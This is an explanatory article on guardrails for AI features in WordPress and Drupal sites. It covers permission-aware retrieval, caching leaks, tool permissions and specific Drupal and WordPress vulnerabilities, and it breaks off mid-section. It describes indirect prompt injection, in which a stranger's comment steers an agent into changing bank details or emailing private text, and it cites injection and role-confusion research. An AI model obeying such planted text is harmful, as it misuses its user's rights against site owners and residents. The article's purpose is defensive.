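# Guardrails for AI features in content management systems: input and output filtering, permissions and their limits

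## What an AI feature in a content management system reads, does and shows

A content management system (CMS) is software in which people with different roles write, store, review and publish the pages of a website. WordPress and Drupal are two well-known open-source examples. Add-ons for both now send text from the site to a large language model and use the reply to answer a visitor, fill in a field or change a page. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one fragment (a token) after another. An AI feature is any site function that uses a model in this way. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can block, rewrite or limit the model's input, its output or what the site does with that output.

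A CMS holds text from people its owner trusts to very different degrees, from administrators to anonymous commenters, and an AI feature may send all of it to the model together.

### Roles, drafts, comments and plugins

A permission is a right to read or change something. The site's owner grants it to a user or a role, and ordinary program code checks it at each attempt. WordPress' *Roles and Capabilities* lists six predefined roles. A subscriber can manage only a personal profile. A contributor can write posts but cannot publish them, and an author can publish only their own. An editor can publish and change anyone's posts, moderate comments, read private pages and, on a single-site installation, put unfiltered HTML or JavaScript into a page. Installing plugins requires the administrator role, and the super admin role is for networks of several sites. CERN's *Roles and Permissions* points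 out that Drupal emphasizes roles that each site creates for itself.

In a content management system, a draft is visible to its writer and to editors, a published page to everyone, and a private page only to roles with permission to read it. Comments differ from drafts and pages because strangers write them. Plugins (called modules in Drupal) add functions to the core software, and most AI features are plugins. WordPress doesn't send anything to an AI company by default. The owner first has to install a plugin such as WordPress's *AI*, connect an account with a provider and switch on each function.

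### Four kinds of AI feature

The AI features that visitors see are mostly chatbots and search boxes that answer in sentences. For this, Drupal recommends the AI Search Block module, which answers questions from the site's own indexed content.

Writing assistants appear in the editing screen. Drupal's assistant corrects spelling, translates, adjusts tone and summarises, according to Drupal's overview of editing tools. The WordPress plugin can draft a reply to a comment. Usually a person presses a button and sees the result before saving it, but the WordPress function Editorial Updates rewrites parts of a post and saves it without a preview, so the editor has to undo any mistakes from the revision history.

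Some features run without anyone pressing a button. Drupal's AI Automators fill a field when somebody saves a page, either at once or later in a scheduled job. WordPress's Comment Moderation sends every new comment to the AI provider and can hold it back for review, so a stranger can trigger the model by commenting. Drupal runs an automator with the permissions of the user who saved the content. If nobody was logged in, the automator runs as an anonymous visitor or as an account that the administrator picks. Drupal advises against picking an administrator's account because the site would then store output in formats such as Full HTML, no matter who wrote the text behind it.

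An agent chooses and calls tools, which are site functions that the model can request, over several steps. When a user requests a private image field on a type of page in one sentence, an agent from Drupal's *AI Agents* module creates the field and changes its storage settings. Agents can also work from outside the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI programs discover and call a site's tools. WordPress offers its functions to these programs through its Abilities API, and they act as logged-in WordPress users, according to the WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents*. Agents are already used beyond demonstrations, with 7,226 sites reporting that they use Drupal's agent module, compared with 24,246 for its general AI module.

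### A town council's website

A hypothetical town council runs an ordinary CMS. Its published pages cover waste collection, planning and parking, and residents can comment on them. The CMS also holds unpublished drafts, including one that sets out next year's parking charges, and staff-only pages with telephone lists and legal advice. The council has switched on three AI features.

| Feature | Who starts it | What it reads | What it can do | Where the reply appears |
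|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor chatbot | Anyone | The question, and passages found on the site | Search the site | The visitor's browser |
| Comment summariser | An editor | All comments under a page | Write a summary | The editor's screen |
| Page-editing agent | A member of staff | The instruction, and every page it opens | Load, change and save pages | The staff screen, and the page itself |

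### One question, step by step

A resident asks the chatbot whether the recycling centre takes garden waste on Sundays. The site has no information about the visitor except that they have not logged in. Anyone on the internet could have typed the question, or could have entered a page of instructions to the model instead.

The site then retrieves material, which means it finds stored content relevant to the question and adds it to what the model receives. Drupal's *AI Search* splits pages into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that places the passage near others of similar meaning. It converts the question in the same way and fetches the nearest passages. Passages are near each other when their subject matter is similar, regardless of who wrote them. If the council has indexed comments as well as pages, a question about garden waste can bring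 back a stranger's comment alongside the waste officer's paragraph, or ahead of it.

Next the site assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one reply: instructions, conversation, retrieved pages and tool results. The site's owner supplies the instructions. In Drupal's *AI Assistant API*, an experimental module, they consist of a main prompt, a system prompt that sets the model's role, and some further directions. camoa's *AI Assistant API*, an unofficial developer guide, lists placeholders that the site can fill in inside the system prompt, including the user's name and the title of the current page. Someone who may choose their own user name can therefore write a few words of the owner's instructions.

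Drupal's sample code for AI Search joins a one-line instruction and the retrieved content into a single string. Other designs use separate messages labelled as coming from the system, the user, the model (the "assistant") or tools, but a label may not match the text's author. In *Move the results to the system prompt instead of Assistant Message*, marcus_johansson, a developer on the Drupal project, described a set-up that passed the result of a site search or other action to the model as an assistant message, which is meant for the model's own earlier words. He proposed using the system prompt instead, which is meant for the operator's words. Either way, a resident's comment found by the search would be labelled as the words of the model or the operator.

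The model returns text, which may be an answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the site's code runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The chatbot can request another search at most. But when a clerk asks the agent to correct the recycling centre's opening hours wherever they appear, each page it loads adds text written by that page's authors, and perhaps by its commenters, to the context in the middle of the task.

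Finally, the site turns the reply into HTML, the markup of web pages, and the browser displays its links and images and runs any script that the site has let through. The model wrote the reply, but anyone who supplied part of the context may have influenced it. The reply may also reach someone other than the person who asked. For example, RAG Search, a Drupal module, caches answers and can optionally match new questions to old ones by meaning, so a later visitor may receive an answer that the model produced for someone else.

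### Instructions, data and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the instructions of whoever wrote the text instead of the operator's. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the chat, from indirect injection, in which the instructions are inside content that the model reads, such as a web page or a document. A commenter on the council's site has no access to the comment summariser, but if a comment contains a line addressed to the summariser, an editor with no ill intent sets off the attack by asking for a summary.

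Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2025), a security advisory of 3 December, covers a fix for an AI module that did not sufficiently filter the model's replies. An attacker could put a prompt injection into user-generated content. Once that content was in the model's context, the injection could cause cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a page runs a script supplied by someone other than the site. Drupal rated the flaw moderately critical and classed its exploitation as theoretical.

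Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a command on the site's database. Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text to the database separately so that it never executes the text. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because a model receives commands and content as a single run of text from which it predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark which part is data, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate the two. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

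Measurements mostly support him. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that were then state of the art and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither prompt engineering nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated them reliably and stayed useful. Those models are now old, but newer work supports the same conclusion. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions, such as two naming styles for the same field, and changed only how each instruction arrived. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23 and 63%. When an operator's policy came first, in the system message, every Qwen model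 tested followed the later instructions in most conflicts, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most conflicts when they took an action.

These were harmless disagreements, not attacks, and the largest commercial models were not among the 14, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an attack on the council's chatbot would succeed. They show that which side of a conflict the model follows can depend on the model family and on how the site's code arranges the context. Drupal's AI module connects to about 95 providers. A site that switches provider may, without editing its instructions, change how reliably the model follows them when a stray line in a comment contradicts them. The owner would probably not notice this from the replies, because by a keyword count at most 3% of the replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged.

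*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) attributes the problem to models' internal representation of who is speaking, which follows a passage's style more than its label. Current models do resist crude attempts. In the paper's agent test, plainly worded hidden commands worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where they worked 26% of the time. But across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as role confusion increased, which suggests that models resist more by recognizing known attacks than by identifying where text comes from.

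Researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numbers that represent data, so that instructions and data have different internal encodings from the first step. It reports better separation even without special safety training, but the separation is not guaranteed. The site also has to tell the model which text is data, which requires knowing who wrote what.

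### Checks that enforce and checks that estimate

Because the model cannot reliably distinguish text by different authors, the site has to set limits around it. Code enforces some of these limits. It checks whether an anonymous visitor has the right to read staff-only pages, and the wording of a question to the chatbot cannot change the result. Code can also check replies against a fixed pattern, for example by rejecting every reply that contains a number in the format of the council's internal extensions.

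Other checks rely on a model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. The model may be a classifier, which labels text as (for example) an attack or harmless, or a second language model that reviews the work of the first. A classifier may well block a resident's harmless comment that says "please ignore the previous notice about bin collections". The share of harmless texts that a filter blocks is its false positive rate. The same classifier may pass an attack phrased as a polite correction. A reviewing model also reads the attacker's text, so an injection can target it too. Drupal's *Guardrails Overview* makes the same division among Drupal's built-in guardrails, labelling a pattern match "deterministic" and a topic check by a language model "non-deterministic".

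A guardrail can be enforced and still be insufficient. For example, the pattern for extension numbers misses a number spelled out in words. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. He would prioritize deterministic limits on what the system can do over attempts to keep hostile text from reaching the model.

Permissions are the strongest of these limits, but they have a gap. Suppose the clerk's agent, while correcting opening hours, loads a page where someone has left a comment telling it to change the bank details for parking fines. The clerk is allowed to edit those details, and the agent works with the clerk's rights. If the agent follows the comment, the permission check passes because it tests only whether the clerk may make the edit. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks a right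 tricks it into using its own.

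## Limiting what the feature can retrieve

A content management system checks a reader's permissions when the reader requests a page. Retrieval usually skips that check because it searches an index, a separate copy of the site's text that has no permission checks unless a developer adds them. If the council's index includes the draft on next year's parking charges, that draft is probably the closest match when a resident asks the chatbot what parking will cost next year.

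The owner could instruct the model not to reveal drafts, but the model might not comply. Permission-aware retrieval keeps the drafts out of the model's context by applying the CMS's permissions at each stage of the search.

### From page to context

When the site splits a page into passages, each passage has to keep the identifiers of the page and field it came from. Otherwise, a paragraph of prices from the draft looks just like one from the published parking page. The vectors don't distinguish the two either, since they represent only subject matter.

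The site stores access data with each vector, such as the page's identifier, whether the page is published, and which roles may read it. For the parking draft, this might be a page number, "unpublished" and "editor".

When a question arrives, the site's code has to identify the user from the login session, because a visitor can type "I manage the parking team" whether or not it's true. If the site connects to the vector database through a single account that can read everything, searches for residents and editors run with the same permissions, so the site's code has to restrict each search to what the user is allowed to read. If the model writes the whole search request, including that restriction, a prompt injection could make it leave the restriction out.

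After the search returns the nearest passages, the site should load each passage's page under the asker's account before adding the passage to the context, so that the CMS's ordinary permission code runs again on current data. The site should also take the text from that page rather than from the index. If an editor deleted a colleague's home telephone number from a public page this morning, the page passes the permission check, but last night's copy in the index still contains the number. Agents' tools need the same permission check, and in June 2026 Drupal fixed a tool that loaded content without sufficiently checking permissions.

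The site then builds the context from the passages that passed. If none passed, the safest reply is that the site has no answer, since a model without passages may make up an answer.

### How Drupal's AI Search applies access data

Drupal's AI Search stores its vectors through Search API, Drupal's general search framework. Search API has an optional "Content access" processor that adds access records to indexed pages and comments. However, balazswmann reports in *Clarify Content access Search API processor compatibility with VDB search backends* that these records didn't seem to reach the vector database, so users without permission to bypass access checks always got an empty list.

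This is one user's observation from testing, not an audit. If it is right, the processor failed closed, meaning that the fault withheld text instead of releasing it. That is the better way to fail, but an administrator whose chatbot finds nothing for visitors may switch the processor off, see answers appear, and not realize that the filter is gone. The fault is also easy to miss because an administrator's account usually has the bypass permission, so search works normally for it. Anyone who sets up AI Search should therefore test it from an anonymous session and from an account with the lowest staff role, using questions whose best match is a page that neither can open.

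### Filtering before the search and after it

A site can apply permissions after the search, by fetching the nearest passages and discarding any the user may not read, or before it, by searching only the passages the user may read.

Filtering after the search is simpler. The index needs no access data, and the CMS's own code checks each passage against current permissions. But passages the asker may not read take up places in the results before they are removed. Suppose the search fetches 10 passages and the asker has a 10% chance of being allowed to read each one. The expected number of usable passages is 10 × 0.1 = 1. If the chances are independent, the probability of having none is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%. Those questions would get no answer, even where the site has a suitable public page just below the tenth result.

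The site can fetch more passages. If the asker may read 10% of the candidates, fetching 44 brings the chance of finding none they may read below 1%, but if they may read only 1%, it takes 459. These figures are optimistic because they treat passages as independent, when passages on one subject tend to come from the same few pages. In the extreme case, all 10 fetched passages come from a single page, and the asker may read either all of them or none. The expected number of readable passages is still one, but the chance of an empty result is 90%. The resident's question about next year's parking charges is close to this case, since the draft probably supplies most of the nearest passages.

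Empty results can also hint that restricted content exists. If the chatbot answers most questions about the council's buildings but finds nothing about selling the old library, the person asking may guess that there is a restricted page on the sale. A count such as "3 of 10 results shown" would be a stronger hint.

Filtering before the search avoids both problems because forbidden passages are never ranked. But it depends on the access data in the index, and a CMS often works out permissions by running code. A plugin might open a page only to its author's department, or only until a certain date. The index can store the outcome of such a rule at one moment, but not the rule itself. Strict filters can also make some vector databases slower or less accurate, because their shortcuts for finding near neighbours are designed for searching the whole collection.

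A careful site therefore both filters before the search, to get enough usable passages, and checks access again when it loads them, to catch outdated access data. The second check can only remove passages, so if the council published a page an hour ago and the index still has it as a draft, residents won't find it until the next indexing run.

A simpler option for a chatbot that serves only the public is to build a separate index from pages that anonymous visitors can already read. The parking draft wouldn't be in that index, so a missing filter couldn't expose it. The council would keep a second index, with access data, for staff.

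### Where enforcement leaks

The most common gap is probably the delay before access changes take effect. If an editor withdraws a page at ten in the morning and the indexing job runs at midnight, the index has the wrong access data for fourteen hours. Passages from deleted pages can remain in the index in the same way. Users' roles can also be out of date. If the site copies roles into the chat session at the start of the day, a clerk who changes department at noon keeps the old access until the session ends. Looking up roles for every question closes that gap.

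Permissions can also apply to individual fields within a page. The council's page about a playground might have a public description and an internal field for complaints, and an indexer that runs with an administrator's rights may combine the two into one passage. The check on loading then passes because residents may view the page, and the complaints enter the context. To prevent this, the site has to leave the restricted field out of the index or store it as separate passages with their own access data.

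Code for field permissions can have flaws, and retrieval that relies on it has the same flaws. The list of Drupal security advisories that begins with *htmLawed* (2026) includes two from 28 October for the Field Permissions module. In one, visitors could view fields set to "Private" on types of content that have no author field. In the other, a user whose role was merely named "administrator" could potentially view and edit protected fields.

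Summaries are harder to track because they are new text. If an editor uses a writing assistant to summarise the staff-only legal advice and saves the result in a public page's introduction, the CMS gives the summary the permissions of the public page. Nothing in the database connects it to the confidential source. A cautious rule is to give generated text the strictest permissions of anything in the model's context until a person decides otherwise. This requires the site to record which pages went into each context, and the rule will sometimes restrict a harmless summary.

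Stored conversations create a similar copy. Suppose a planning officer asks the staff assistant about a land purchase, and the site saves the exchange so that the officer can resume it. If the officer later loses access to the purchase file, the saved exchange still contains passages from it, and resuming the chat puts them back in the context without a search. Support staff who can read chat logs may see them too. A user's own input also needs protection. In one of the October flaws in Drupal's AI module, the module wrote the audio from every speech-to-text request to the same temporary file and did not delete it, so an attacker able to read the file's directory could get another user's recording.

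Finally, permissions may be wrong from the start. Over-sharing means giving more people access to a page than its owner intended. For example, somebody may have published the council's staff telephone list years ago so that one contractor could open it. No menu links to the page, so few people would have come across it, but the chatbot can find it for anyone who asks for a planning officer's direct number. The permission checks work correctly and still allow this, because the page is public.

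A flaw elsewhere on the site can cause the same problem. The Fasttoggle module gives staff quick links for publishing and unpublishing content. Drupal reported in October that a user with permission to use the module could publish a draft they weren't allowed to view. Once the index picked up the change, retrieval would treat the draft as public. Before switching on a chatbot, a site owner can search the planned index from an anonymous session for words such as "salary", "confidential" and "home address", and correct the permissions on whatever turns up.

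### Cached results and CVE-2026-118550

A cache saves results so that the site doesn't have to repeat the work. Suppose an editor searches for next year's parking charges. The search runs with the editor's rights and properly returns the draft, and the site saves the result under the words of the question. If a resident then asks the same question, the site returns the saved result without searching, so the permission filter never runs.

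On 28 October 2026 Drupal published an advisory for an access bypass in AI Search (CVE-2026-118550). The entry does not describe the cause. Digital Matters' *Drupal AI Module Advisories* (2026) gives the main condition as AI Search with result caching on, and rates the risk 10 out of 25, or "moderately critical". The caching condition fits the example of the editor and the resident, but it doesn't prove that the flaw worked that way. stack.watch (2026), a website that collects vulnerability records, lists the flaw under the use of a web browser cache containing sensitive information, with a severity of 5.9 out of 10. The records don't show whether the leak came from a browser's cache, which would mostly affect people who share a computer, or from a cache on the server, which could reach anyone who asks a similar question.

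The sources are also unclear about which versions are affected. Digital Matters gives 1.4.11 and 1.5.2 as the releases that fix the flaw, but stack.watch lists the affected ranges as "to 1.4.11" and "to 1.5.2", which readers could take to include those releases. The 1.3 series has no fix because Drupal no longer supports it. The advisory covers the old AI Search submodule. Drupal recommends moving to the standalone AI Search module, but that module had the same vulnerability, so site owners who had already moved also needed to update.

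Caches have exposed private material in Drupal even without AI. Drupal's advisory list beginning with *Next.js* (2025) includes a flaw in Drupal core that sometimes sent private files with a header allowing shared caches to store them. The Media Alias Display module had a similar flaw and needed another advisory in October 2026 because the earlier fix was incomplete.

To cache search results safely, a site can save each one under both the question and the asker's rights, so that an editor's result is available only to people with the same access, and discard saved results when a page or a role changes. Alternatively, it can repeat the permission check on every passage from the cache. Neither method is enough for finished answers, because an answer may mix several pages and the site can't remove one page's contribution from a paragraph the model has already written. Modules that match new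 questions to old ones by meaning, as RAG Search can, increase the risk, because the resident could get the editor's saved answer without using the same words.

### Letting a model decide who may read what

All of these checks rely on access data that somebody has to enter and keep up to date. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARBITER* that fixed labels take a lot of work to maintain and are never perfect. They tested whether a language model could instead judge access from a description of the user's role. An administrator could then change a role by rewriting a sentence.

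ARBITER processes a question in five stages. First, an input filter, a language model given instructions and a few worked examples, checks whether the question suits the user's role. The system then adds the role to the question and searches for similar passages. Adding the role makes suitable passages more likely to come up but doesn't exclude unsuitable ones. Next, a model writes an answer. A smaller model checks the answer against the retrieved text, and an output filter checks whether the answer suits the role. The same language model acts as input filter, writer and output filter.

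Because companies don't release their confidential documents, the test used the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. The documents were 603 spell descriptions, each tagged with the character types that can cast the spell, and each user's role was a character type. A wizard asking about a healing spell, for example, should get no answer. Of the 389 test questions, 261 were forbidden for the user's role and 128 were permitted.

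For comparison, the researchers ran a fixed filter that released a document only if the user's role exactly matched one of its tags. They reported accuracy, the share of all questions handled correctly, and F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked questions that were forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, the best of the four models, and the counts in its last two rows are calculated from the published precision and recall.

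| | ARBITER | Fixed role filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 91% |
| F1 | 89% | 93% |
| Precision | 87% | 89% |
| Recall | 91% | 98% |
| Forbidden questions let through, of 261 | about 23 | about 5 |
| Permitted questions blocked, of 128 | about 35 | about 32 |

Lorenzo and colleagues describe ARBITER's results as close to those of the fixed filter. That is fair for accuracy and F1, but those scores understate the difference for confidential pages. The two systems blocked almost the same number of permitted questions, so nearly all of the gap comes from forbidden questions, which ARBITER let through four to five times as often as the fixed filter.

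None of the fixed filter's five failures released a document to the wrong user. The paper attributes such cases to the model answering from its own knowledge of a popular game. No model has learned the council's unpublished parking charges from public text, so a fixed filter should do better on a real site. But the test also favoured the fixed filter, because the tags were correct. The experiment therefore couldn't show what happens when someone labels a page wrongly, the problem ARBITER was designed to address.

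The 15% error rate includes both forbidden questions that ARBITER let through (about 9% of them) and permitted questions that it blocked (about 28%). The number of each on a real site depends on what people ask. Suppose the council's staff ask 1,000 questions a month, and 20 of them concern pages that the asker may not read. At the same rates, ARBITER would let through about 2 forbidden questions and refuse about 270 permitted ones.

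The 9% also applies only to a single attempt. Someone who wants a page can rephrase the question, which would not help against a fixed filter. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. This is only a rough guide, because rewordings of one question are not really independent, and people looking for a way through will also learn from each refusal.

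The results also depend on the model. The other three models reached 75 to 82% accuracy. With Llama3.1-8B, ARBITER let through slightly fewer forbidden questions, about 7%, but blocked roughly 63% of the permitted ones. Used alone, the output filter caught 87% of forbidden questions with Qwen2.5-14B and 44% with DeepSeek-r1. The researchers chose these small models from 2024 and early 2025 because companies can run them on their own computers. Current models would probably do better, but they would still be predicting whether access is allowed, and a site that changed its model would have to measure the errors again.

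A model can be useful as an extra check after the fixed permission code. It could hold back a passage that the code has approved but that looks like a staff telephone list published by mistake. Errors in this extra check can leave users without some answers, but can't give anyone access that the CMS refuses.

### Permissions inside the model

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where restricted text is already in the model's context, which permission-aware retrieval tries to prevent. The method leaves the text there and changes the model's internal computation according to the user's permissions, so that the answer omits what the user may not see.

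Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it processes. The researchers gave a model the same question and documents with and without a description of the user's permissions, and compared the hidden states. Different permissions moved the hidden states in different directions, and stronger permissions moved them further. Most of the movement was along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of it.

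PERMIT learns a small set of such directions, written as a matrix R. It takes the part of a hidden state h that lies along them, z = Rh, and replaces it with a version z′ adjusted for the user's permission level. The new hidden state is h + αRᵀ(z′ − z), where α sets the strength of the change. One variant shifts and recombines the components of z, and the other scales each one down. Training leaves the original model unchanged and adds only a small set of parameters for each permission level.

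Sun and colleagues drew their test data from a collection of about 16,000 healthcare documents with four roles, such as medical practitioner and accountant. They gave each role four levels of access to the fields in its documents. They report that between 0.0 and 2.5% of answers disclosed restricted information, and that F1, which here measures how well the answers kept the permitted facts, was more than 18% higher than with an earlier method.

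This could help where permitted and restricted facts are mixed in one paragraph that nobody can easily split. It would be a poor replacement for filtering, and the researchers present it as a complement to controls on data. At 2.5%, one answer in 40 still contains something it shouldn't. That rate was measured on prepared questions, so an attacker who chooses the questions might obtain more. The method also needs example answers for every permission level, which is a lot of work on a site that creates its own roles. Most CMS owners couldn't install it, because they send text to a commercial provider and have no access to the model's hidden states. By the time the provider receives that text, the restricted page has already left the site.

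### Permitted text can still be hostile

Read permissions determine who may see a text but don't indicate whether its author is trustworthy. A public comment on the council's parking page is open to everybody, so it passes both the filter before the search and the check on loading for every user, including the editor working on next year's charges. When the editor asks the staff assistant to compare the draft with the published page, retrieval may correctly return the draft, the page and the comment. If the comment contains a prompt injection, a stranger's instructions are now in the same context as a confidential document. In 2025, researchers used EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show that an outsider's email could exploit this combination to extract private data.

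The site can reduce this risk by leaving comments out of the staff index, but the feature then can't retrieve any useful information residents have posted there. It can also store the author's role with each passage, alongside the readers' roles, and keep strangers' text out of any context that contains restricted pages. That rule depends on knowing who wrote each passage, but a CMS records only who saved it. When a trusted editor pastes a resident's letter into a page, the index will list the editor as the letter's author.

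## Limiting what the feature can do: tools and the rights they run with

A stranger's comment that reaches a chatbot without tools can at worst cause a wrong answer or one that reveals private information from the context. If the chatbot has tools, the comment may also cause it to change a page, send an email or create an account. However, the site's code runs every tool and can check the user's rights first, as it does when somebody presses "Save".

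### The parts of a WordPress ability

WordPress calls a tool of this kind an ability. With version 6.9, WordPress (2025) introduced the Abilities API, a central registry in which plugins describe their functions in a common format. Suppose the council's developer registers an ability for correcting opening hours. It would consist of:

- a name, such as `council/update-hours`, and a description that helps the model choose the right tool
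- an input schema, which defines the data a caller has to send, here a page number and up to 100 characters of text
- an output schema, which defines the data that comes back
- a permission callback, a function that decides whether the current user may run the ability with this input
- an execute callback, the function that changes the page.

If the input doesn't match the schema, WordPress returns an error without running either callback, according to WordPress' *PHP reference*. This limits what a misled model can request. The council's ability could put the wrong hours on a page, but it couldn't change anyone's role, because the input has no field for a role. The reference also includes a much broader example ability, which sets any WordPress option to any value. Only administrators may run it, but an administrator's agent that followed an injection could use it to change the role that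 new accounts receive.

Developers can also label an ability as read-only or destructive. These labels are hints for the calling program, and WordPress doesn't enforce them. A label can be wrong, even in the reference, which defines a non-destructive ability as one that only adds things but labels the example that overwrites options as non-destructive. An AI program that asked for confirmation only before destructive actions would run that ability without asking.

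The permission callback became compulsory in version 0.2.0, an early release described in WordPress' *Abilities API*, but WordPress can't check whether the callback tests anything. For an ability that returns the site's name and address, the reference uses a built-in function that always returns "true". A developer who copied that line into an ability that deletes pages would meet the requirement and let anyone run it. The WordPress Developer Blog warns against using that function for destructive operations.

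A permission callback can work correctly and still allow too much. The reference's example for sending email checks that the user may publish posts but doesn't restrict the recipient. An agent working for an author could email private text to an attacker and still pass the check. WordPress 7.1 lets plugins add tests of an ability's input, and WordPress (2026) gives the example of a rule that accepts only recipients at one domain. With that rule, the council's agent could email colleagues but not outsiders, whatever text it had read.

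### One call from an outside AI program

The MCP Adapter, an official WordPress package, offers abilities to outside AI programs as tools. Suppose a clerk asks an AI program on an office computer to correct the recycling centre's Sunday hours. The program logs in with a WordPress user name and an application password, a separate password that WordPress issues for other software. The site then treats the program's requests as if that user had made them.

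The adapter gives the program three tools. One lists the available abilities, one describes a single ability, and one runs it. When the program asks to run the opening-hours ability, the adapter takes these steps, according to *Default MCP Server*, part of its documentation:

1. It checks that the user has logged in and has the `read` capability.
2. It checks that a developer has marked the ability as public, which opens it to MCP programs.
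3. It checks that the ability exists.
4. It runs the permission callback.
5. It runs the ability with the program's input.
6. It returns the result.

The first check excludes almost nobody who has an account, because every logged-in user, including subscribers, has the `read` capability, as InstaWP points out in a review of the adapter. On the council's site, a resident who had registered to comment could connect an AI program and pass the first three checks. Only the permission callback would treat the resident differently from the clerk.

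The callback also has to check whether the user may edit the specific page. *Transport Permission Callbacks*, an older page of the adapter's documentation, gives an example with two checks. The server admits anyone with the general right to edit posts, and the ability then checks whether the user may edit the post in the request. A note in the code describes the first check as admitting editors and administrators, but WordPress gives contributors the same right. Without the second check, a contributor could use an agent to rewrite the council's published pages.

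Developers can replace the adapter's first check with their own function. According to the older documentation, the adapter admitted any logged-in user if that function crashed. InstaWP reports that the adapter now refuses the request. InstaWP also warns that if the function wrongly returns "true", the adapter doesn't log the mistake.

Abilities are private by default, and the adapter's official Packagist page, *wordpress / mcp-adapter*, lists two settings that make one public. Checking those settings won't show a site owner every exposed ability, because a plugin can set up its own MCP server with a list of abilities, and the adapter then offers them even if they aren't flagged as public. WordPress's REST API, its general interface for other programs, can also run abilities and has a separate setting. An inventory of what agents can do has to cover all three routes.

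### Plugins that can reverse a denial

WordPress plugins can change how other plugins work by attaching code to named points called hooks. Version 7.1 added several hooks to the Abilities API, and WordPress (2026) gives the order in which they run. Normally, WordPress fills in missing input, validates the input, checks permission, runs the ability and validates the output.

One hook runs directly after the permission callback. Any plugin can use it to add a restriction or to turn a refusal into permission, and WordPress advises plugin developers to take particular care with it. The original proposal in WordPress's development tracker lists temporarily raising permissions for batch operations among the hook's uses. A plugin might raise permissions during a nightly import and mistakenly leave them raised. The opening-hours ability would still have a correct permission callback, but WordPress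 would ignore its refusals.

Another hook runs before validation and the permission check, and can return a result without either. WordPress suggests using it for caching, among other things. A plugin that caches results at this point could give a subscriber a result it had stored for an editor, which is the same problem as with the editor's saved search.

A malicious plugin gains little from these hooks, because any plugin can already read and change the site's database directly. The hooks matter more when a plugin's developer makes a mistake. The owner can't tell who can run an ability from its code alone, because any other plugin on the site could change that. The owner can check by logging in as a subscriber and calling each exposed ability, then repeating the test after installing a plugin.

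Version 7.1 also has a hook that runs at the start of every call, including calls that WordPress later refuses. A site owner could use it to log attempts such as an agent trying and failing to delete forty pages overnight. The hook receives the raw input, which may contain passwords or personal information, so WordPress advises against storing it indiscriminately.

### Tools in Drupal's AI Agents

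In Drupal's AI Agents module, an agent is a saved configuration that includes the tools it may use. Some tools come from Drupal core's "actions", ready-made operations such as publishing a page or blocking a user, which staff normally start from an administration screen. An existing function may rely on checks built into the screen where people use it. An agent that runs the function as a tool skips that screen, so the tool needs its own checks.

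On 24 June 2026, Drupal published three advisories about access checks. The first, for CVE-2026-13235, covers core actions that the general AI module offers as tools. Drupal (2026) reports that some of these actions didn't check access correctly and that others had no access level defined. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to be able to communicate with an agent that had these tools, and the site had to offer the tools to users without special privileges. Versions 1.2.17, 1.3.8 and 1.4.3 fix the flaw.

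The second flaw, CVE-2026-13236, is the missing check in the tool that loads content. Drupal rated it 9 out of 25, or "less critical". Exploiting it was simple but required a user account and access to an agent with the affected tool. An attacker could read some private content but not change it. Drupal classed exploitation as theoretical and the vulnerable configuration as uncommon.

In the third flaw, CVE-2026-13237, an agent that used the same tool twice in one request could carry parameters over from the first call to the second. Drupal (2026) calls these parameters "deterministic", which probably means that the site sets them instead of the model. For example, if a site limits one search to staff pages and the next to public pages, the second search could inherit the first limit and return staff pages. The tool can then disclose information even if the permission check is correct, because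 it isn't doing what the site configured. Drupal says only that the flaw occurred "under certain circumstances". Versions 1.1.4, 1.2.5 and 1.3.1 of AI Agents fix both this flaw and the second.

The requirement that an attacker have access to the agent is weaker protection than it appears, because a resident who can't open the council's staff agent can still leave a comment on a page that it will read. If the comment gets the agent to request a core action that the clerk has no right to use, a missing check lets the action go ahead. So a council still needs these updates even if only staff can use its agents.

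### Whose rights a tool uses

Permission checks apply to the account a tool runs under. This can be a powerful service account, the account of the person who made the request, or a dedicated account with few rights.

A service account is easy to set up because every tool works for everyone. AI Engine, a WordPress plugin with more than 100,000 active installations, used one for its MCP server. A program that presented the right token got administrator rights and could use the server's tools to edit posts, create users and change roles. Any mistake in the token check could therefore expose the whole site.

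The security company Wordfence reported three such mistakes within a year. *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) describes the first, in which the plugin admitted any logged-in user who presented no token. *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) describes the second, in which an optional setting put the token into a web address that WordPress listed publicly. *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) describes the third, in which the plugin accepted any valid OAuth token without checking that its owner was an administrator. OAuth is a system in which a user approves a program's access and the program receives a token. The severity scores in the table are on CVSS, a common scale from 0 to 10.

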